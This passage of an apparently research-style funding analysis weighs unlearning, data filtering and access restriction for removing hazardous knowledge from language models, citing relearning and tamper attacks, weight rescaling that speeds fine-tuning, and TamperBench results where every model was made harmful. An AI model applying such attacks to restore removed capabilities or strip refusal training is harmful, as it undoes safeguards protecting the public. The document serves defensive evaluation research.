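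Modest changes in the estimates would reverse the choice. If the chance of feasibility is $p$, unlearning is worth $1 + 9p$, which exceeds filtering's payoff of 3 once $p$ is above about 22%. Two people who put the chance at 15% and 25% would fund opposite programmes, even if they agreed on everything else. A lower payoff from filtering could also reverse the choice on its own. If it were 2 instead of 3, unlearning would be the better choice even at 15%.

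If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, a funder with $10 million could spend up to about $2.6 million on a perfect test and still expect to do at least as well as by putting everything into filtering now. A small, decisive experiment can be better than either a large unlearning programme, which would commit the money at an expected payoff of 2.35, or no unlearning research, which would leave the funder unable to find out whether the payoff of 10 was available.

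Real tests are imperfect, partly because a funder can only test particular methods. If the chosen method passes 60% of the time when durable removal is feasible and never when it isn't, the value of the test falls from 1.05 to 0.63, which is still substantial.

### Why another benchmark gain should move nobody

A test that methods can pass without removing anything is worth much less. Suppose a new method lowers a small model's WMDP score, which would certainly happen if durable removal were feasible and would happen 80% of the time if it weren't, because suppression lowers the score too. The result should raise the funder's estimate only to

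$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

That is still below 22%, so the test has no value to the funder, who would choose filtering whatever the result. Ataee and Triantafillou give a reason to expect such false passes. They found, across 12 methods, four models and three benchmarks, that methods with similar forgetting scores could change the models internally in very different ways.

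Surviving a short attack is not much better. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tests its defence on WMDP with attacks of 150 updates, which a real attacker could easily exceed. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences of refusal training by extending the same attack to three passes through the harmful data. In most cases the resistance did not last, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models.

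*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best available benchmark of tamper resistance, shows how much the attacker's effort matters. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For each model and attack, the researchers searched 40 attack settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack.

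They also tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which on its own could have looked like a near-complete success. But under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or of the other defence in the comparison kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model.

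TamperBench does not yet provide the test that a funder of unlearning needs. Hossain and colleagues studied refusals rather than missing knowledge, though their software can be used for both. Most of their models had eight billion parameters or fewer, though they also ran a few preliminary attacks on models of 32 and 70 billion. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that no evaluation framework covers the full range of tampering attacks. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

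One more broken unlearning method should not change funders' views much either. If 95% of new methods would fail even when durable removal is feasible, another failure lowers the estimated chance that it is feasible only from 15% to about 14%.

### What would raise the value of unlearning

The result to look for is a post-training method that leaves the attacker no head start over someone teaching the subject to a model that never learned it. Let $C_U^k(a)$ be the compute needed to bring the unlearned model to accuracy $a$ with attack settings $k$, and $C_N^k(a)$ the same for the never-taught model. The comparison is

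$$\rho(a) = \frac{\min_k C_U^k(a)}{\min_k C_N^k(a)}$$

A ratio near 1 at every accuracy means that the two relearning curves match. Each minimum is over the best settings attackers can find, so a method can't score well just because one attack works poorly against it. The unlearned model should also do no better than the never-taught one on held-out facts. The method should use a small share of the compute that retraining takes, say 5%, or the developer might as well filter the data and retrain.

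Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to matching relearning curves, though only on small models. They first showed that matching outputs is not enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate an English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When fine-tuned on Korean, the imitator still learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same English-only model had no such advantage.

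Their method, UNDO, builds on this. It suppresses the unwanted knowledge with ordinary unlearning, damages the weights, and then repairs the model by training it to imitate the suppressed version. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. A higher $\alpha$ destroys more of what the weights still contain, but makes the repair more expensive.

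At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, but it used 60% to 80% of the compute, far above 5%. The tasks were Korean text and arithmetic, although UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The compute matters less for developers who already distil a large model into a cheaper one, because they would only have to add an unlearning step beforehand, and this makes distillation the most promising route to a practical result.

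A cheaper method has produced the best scores on held-out facts. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Zeguan Xiao and colleagues start from the observation that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which are also the ones that unlearning changes most and relearning restores most easily. Their method removes these directions from the unlearning loss so that training changes the rest. They combined it with two existing techniques on Llama-3.1-8B:

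| Held-out facts | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 0.09 |
| WMDP cyber | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.18 |
| Years | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 0.12 |

General knowledge barely fell. Unlearning WMDP biology, for example, lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.5%. The model learned these biology facts in pretraining, so the result is a reason not to put the chance of durable removal at zero.

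Their theory also suggests that a longer attack could defeat the method. It predicts that after $T$ attack steps, the share recovered along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is about $1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$, for some constant $c$. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would then take a hundred times as many steps to recover. If a short attack costs $0.32, one a hundred times as long would cost about $32. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training couldn't reliably rebuild these low-variance directions, but their argument relies on a simplified model of training. They ran the attacks themselves, did not test quantization, and did not compare relearning curves with those of a model that was never taught the removed knowledge.

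Independent attackers need to test any defence that might reverse the judgment. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best result other teams have confirmed is resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also calls for tests by attackers who know the unlearning procedure and can adapt to it.

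A useful next test would need no new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both an unfiltered model and filtered ones. Researchers could apply Xiao and colleagues' method to the unfiltered model, use a filtered model as an approximate control for one that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, and give outside teams both models and a full description of the method.

### What would lower the value of filtering

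Filtering would deserve less money if its advantage over unlearning disappeared under better attacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that this may already have happened. They took O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models and rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged in exact arithmetic. The rescaling took almost no computation but changed how fast the models learned.

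A toy model shows how this is possible. Let the output be $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights and the right answer is $x$. The output is always zero both when $a=0, b=1$ and when $a=b=0$, so it contains no information about the answer in either case. One step of gradient descent can make the first model perfect, but gradient descent never changes the second, because both gradients are zero. How quickly a model relearns therefore depends on more than the information in its outputs.

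Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each version on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, with three random seeds. Average accuracy afterwards, in per cent, was:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scaling | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original scaling | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

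Measuring tamper resistance with a single attack can be misleading. In the last row, the slowed model looked slightly more resistant than the filtered one on held-out questions, even though it had never lost any knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account. The table doesn't establish this, because its third row compares a filtered model rescaled to help the attacker with an unfiltered model that wasn't rescaled. An attacker could try to speed up both. Under their own theory, a guarantee must cover the fastest version of a model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest versions of each. The filtered model also stayed six points behind on held-out questions, although that gap is uncertain with three seeds. The attack was also short, at 293 updates compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps.

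Researchers could settle the matter cheaply by testing 40 attack settings on each model, including different scalings and optimisers, with three seeds each. The 240 runs would cost about $10,000 at $42 a run. If the filtered model lost its advantage, the main argument for preferring filtering would no longer hold.

Filtering would also lose value if larger models could infer the missing facts from permitted text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and cite experiments in which models drew general conclusions from evidence scattered through their training data. The trend so far favours filtering, since its effect grew with model size for both medicine and viral proteins. To test this further, researchers could train a filtered and an unfiltered model of about 30 billion parameters and ask experts to mark which test questions a model could answer by inference from the permitted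 text. If the gap between the models' scores were smaller than at seven billion parameters, especially on those questions, filtering would be a poor long-term research priority.

A third threat is synthetic relearning data. If text written by widely available AI models could teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks, an attacker would no longer need expert help to build a dataset. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining the data is, and O'Brien and colleagues' deliberately false documents do not resolve this.

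The test should use a harmless subject, such as medieval law, that the developer has filtered out for the purpose. Researchers would compare relearning from expert texts with relearning from the same amount of model-written text. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 305 million tokens would cost about $1,500.

### What would favour access restriction over both

Unlearning and filtering would both lose value if a model without the hazardous knowledge could help almost as much once it had the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions suggest this is true for looking up facts, but it is uncertain for harder work. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than non-experts and that the same might be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

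Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long tasks on a harmless subject, including finding the cause of a failed experiment. If the models did about equally well, deletion would give little protection against anyone who can find the documents, and funding should move to controlling who can use capable models and sensitive data. If the unfiltered model did much better, deletion would be worth something even when search is available.

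A trial with people would be more convincing but much more expensive. At an assumed $25 an hour, paying 150 people for 20 hours a week over eight weeks would cost $600,000, before laboratory costs. The 2025 trial of that size was too small to detect a moderate benefit, so the model comparison should come first.

If removed knowledge remained easy to recover as models grew, that would also favour restricting access. Maiwald and colleagues already conclude from their protein models that developers may need to control access to the models or the data.

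Access restriction also needs to be tested. With the provider's consent, a funder could pay testers to apply for vetted access under false credentials and count how many are approved. If most were, poor results for deletion would not be enough to justify funding existing vetting programmes, though they might justify funding better ones.

### What the tests would cost and how funding should respond

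Most of these experiments need a model trained on the full dataset and a matching model trained on filtered data. Unlearning can be applied to the first, and the second can serve as a control that was never taught the filtered material. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and rental prices, training two 30-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each would cost about $650,000 in total. If the filter also removed a harmless subject, the same pair could be used for the synthetic-data and search tests.

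The cost estimates below include an assumed $200,000 in pay for outside attackers in each unlearning test, but not the salaries of the researchers who run the experiments.

| Test | Rough cost | Result that should change funding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair attack on the existing filtered and unfiltered models | $10,000 | The filtered model has no advantage | Stop favouring filtering for open-weight models |
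| Best unlearning method on the existing models, with outside attackers | $215,000 | Its relearning curve matches the filtered model's | Pay for the larger test |
| Same test on a new 30-billion-parameter pair | $0.9–1.1 million | The curves match again, at under 5% of the cost of retraining | Give unlearning at least as much as filtering |
| Inference from permitted text, on the new pair | A few thousand dollars more | The gap between the models is smaller than at seven billion parameters | Cut filtering |
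| Synthetic relearning text, on the new pair | A few thousand dollars more | It works about as well as expert text | Shift money from filtering to access restriction |
| Search and long tasks, on the new pair | A few thousand dollars more | The filtered model does about as well | Shift money from both kinds of deletion to access restriction |

The whole plan would cost about $1.1 million to $1.4 million, well below the $2.6 million in the illustrative example, though the example's payoffs are invented and these tests would be imperfect. A funder should pay for the plan in stages. If outside attackers quickly break the best unlearning method on the existing models, there is no reason to repeat that test at 30 billion parameters, although the larger pair might still be worth training for the questions about filtering and search.

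The funder should publish the thresholds before the attacks begin, including how close two curves must be to count as a match. The allowance for chance differences should be based on how much several control models differ from one another. Training several control models with 30 billion parameters would be expensive, but smaller ones could give a rough estimate.
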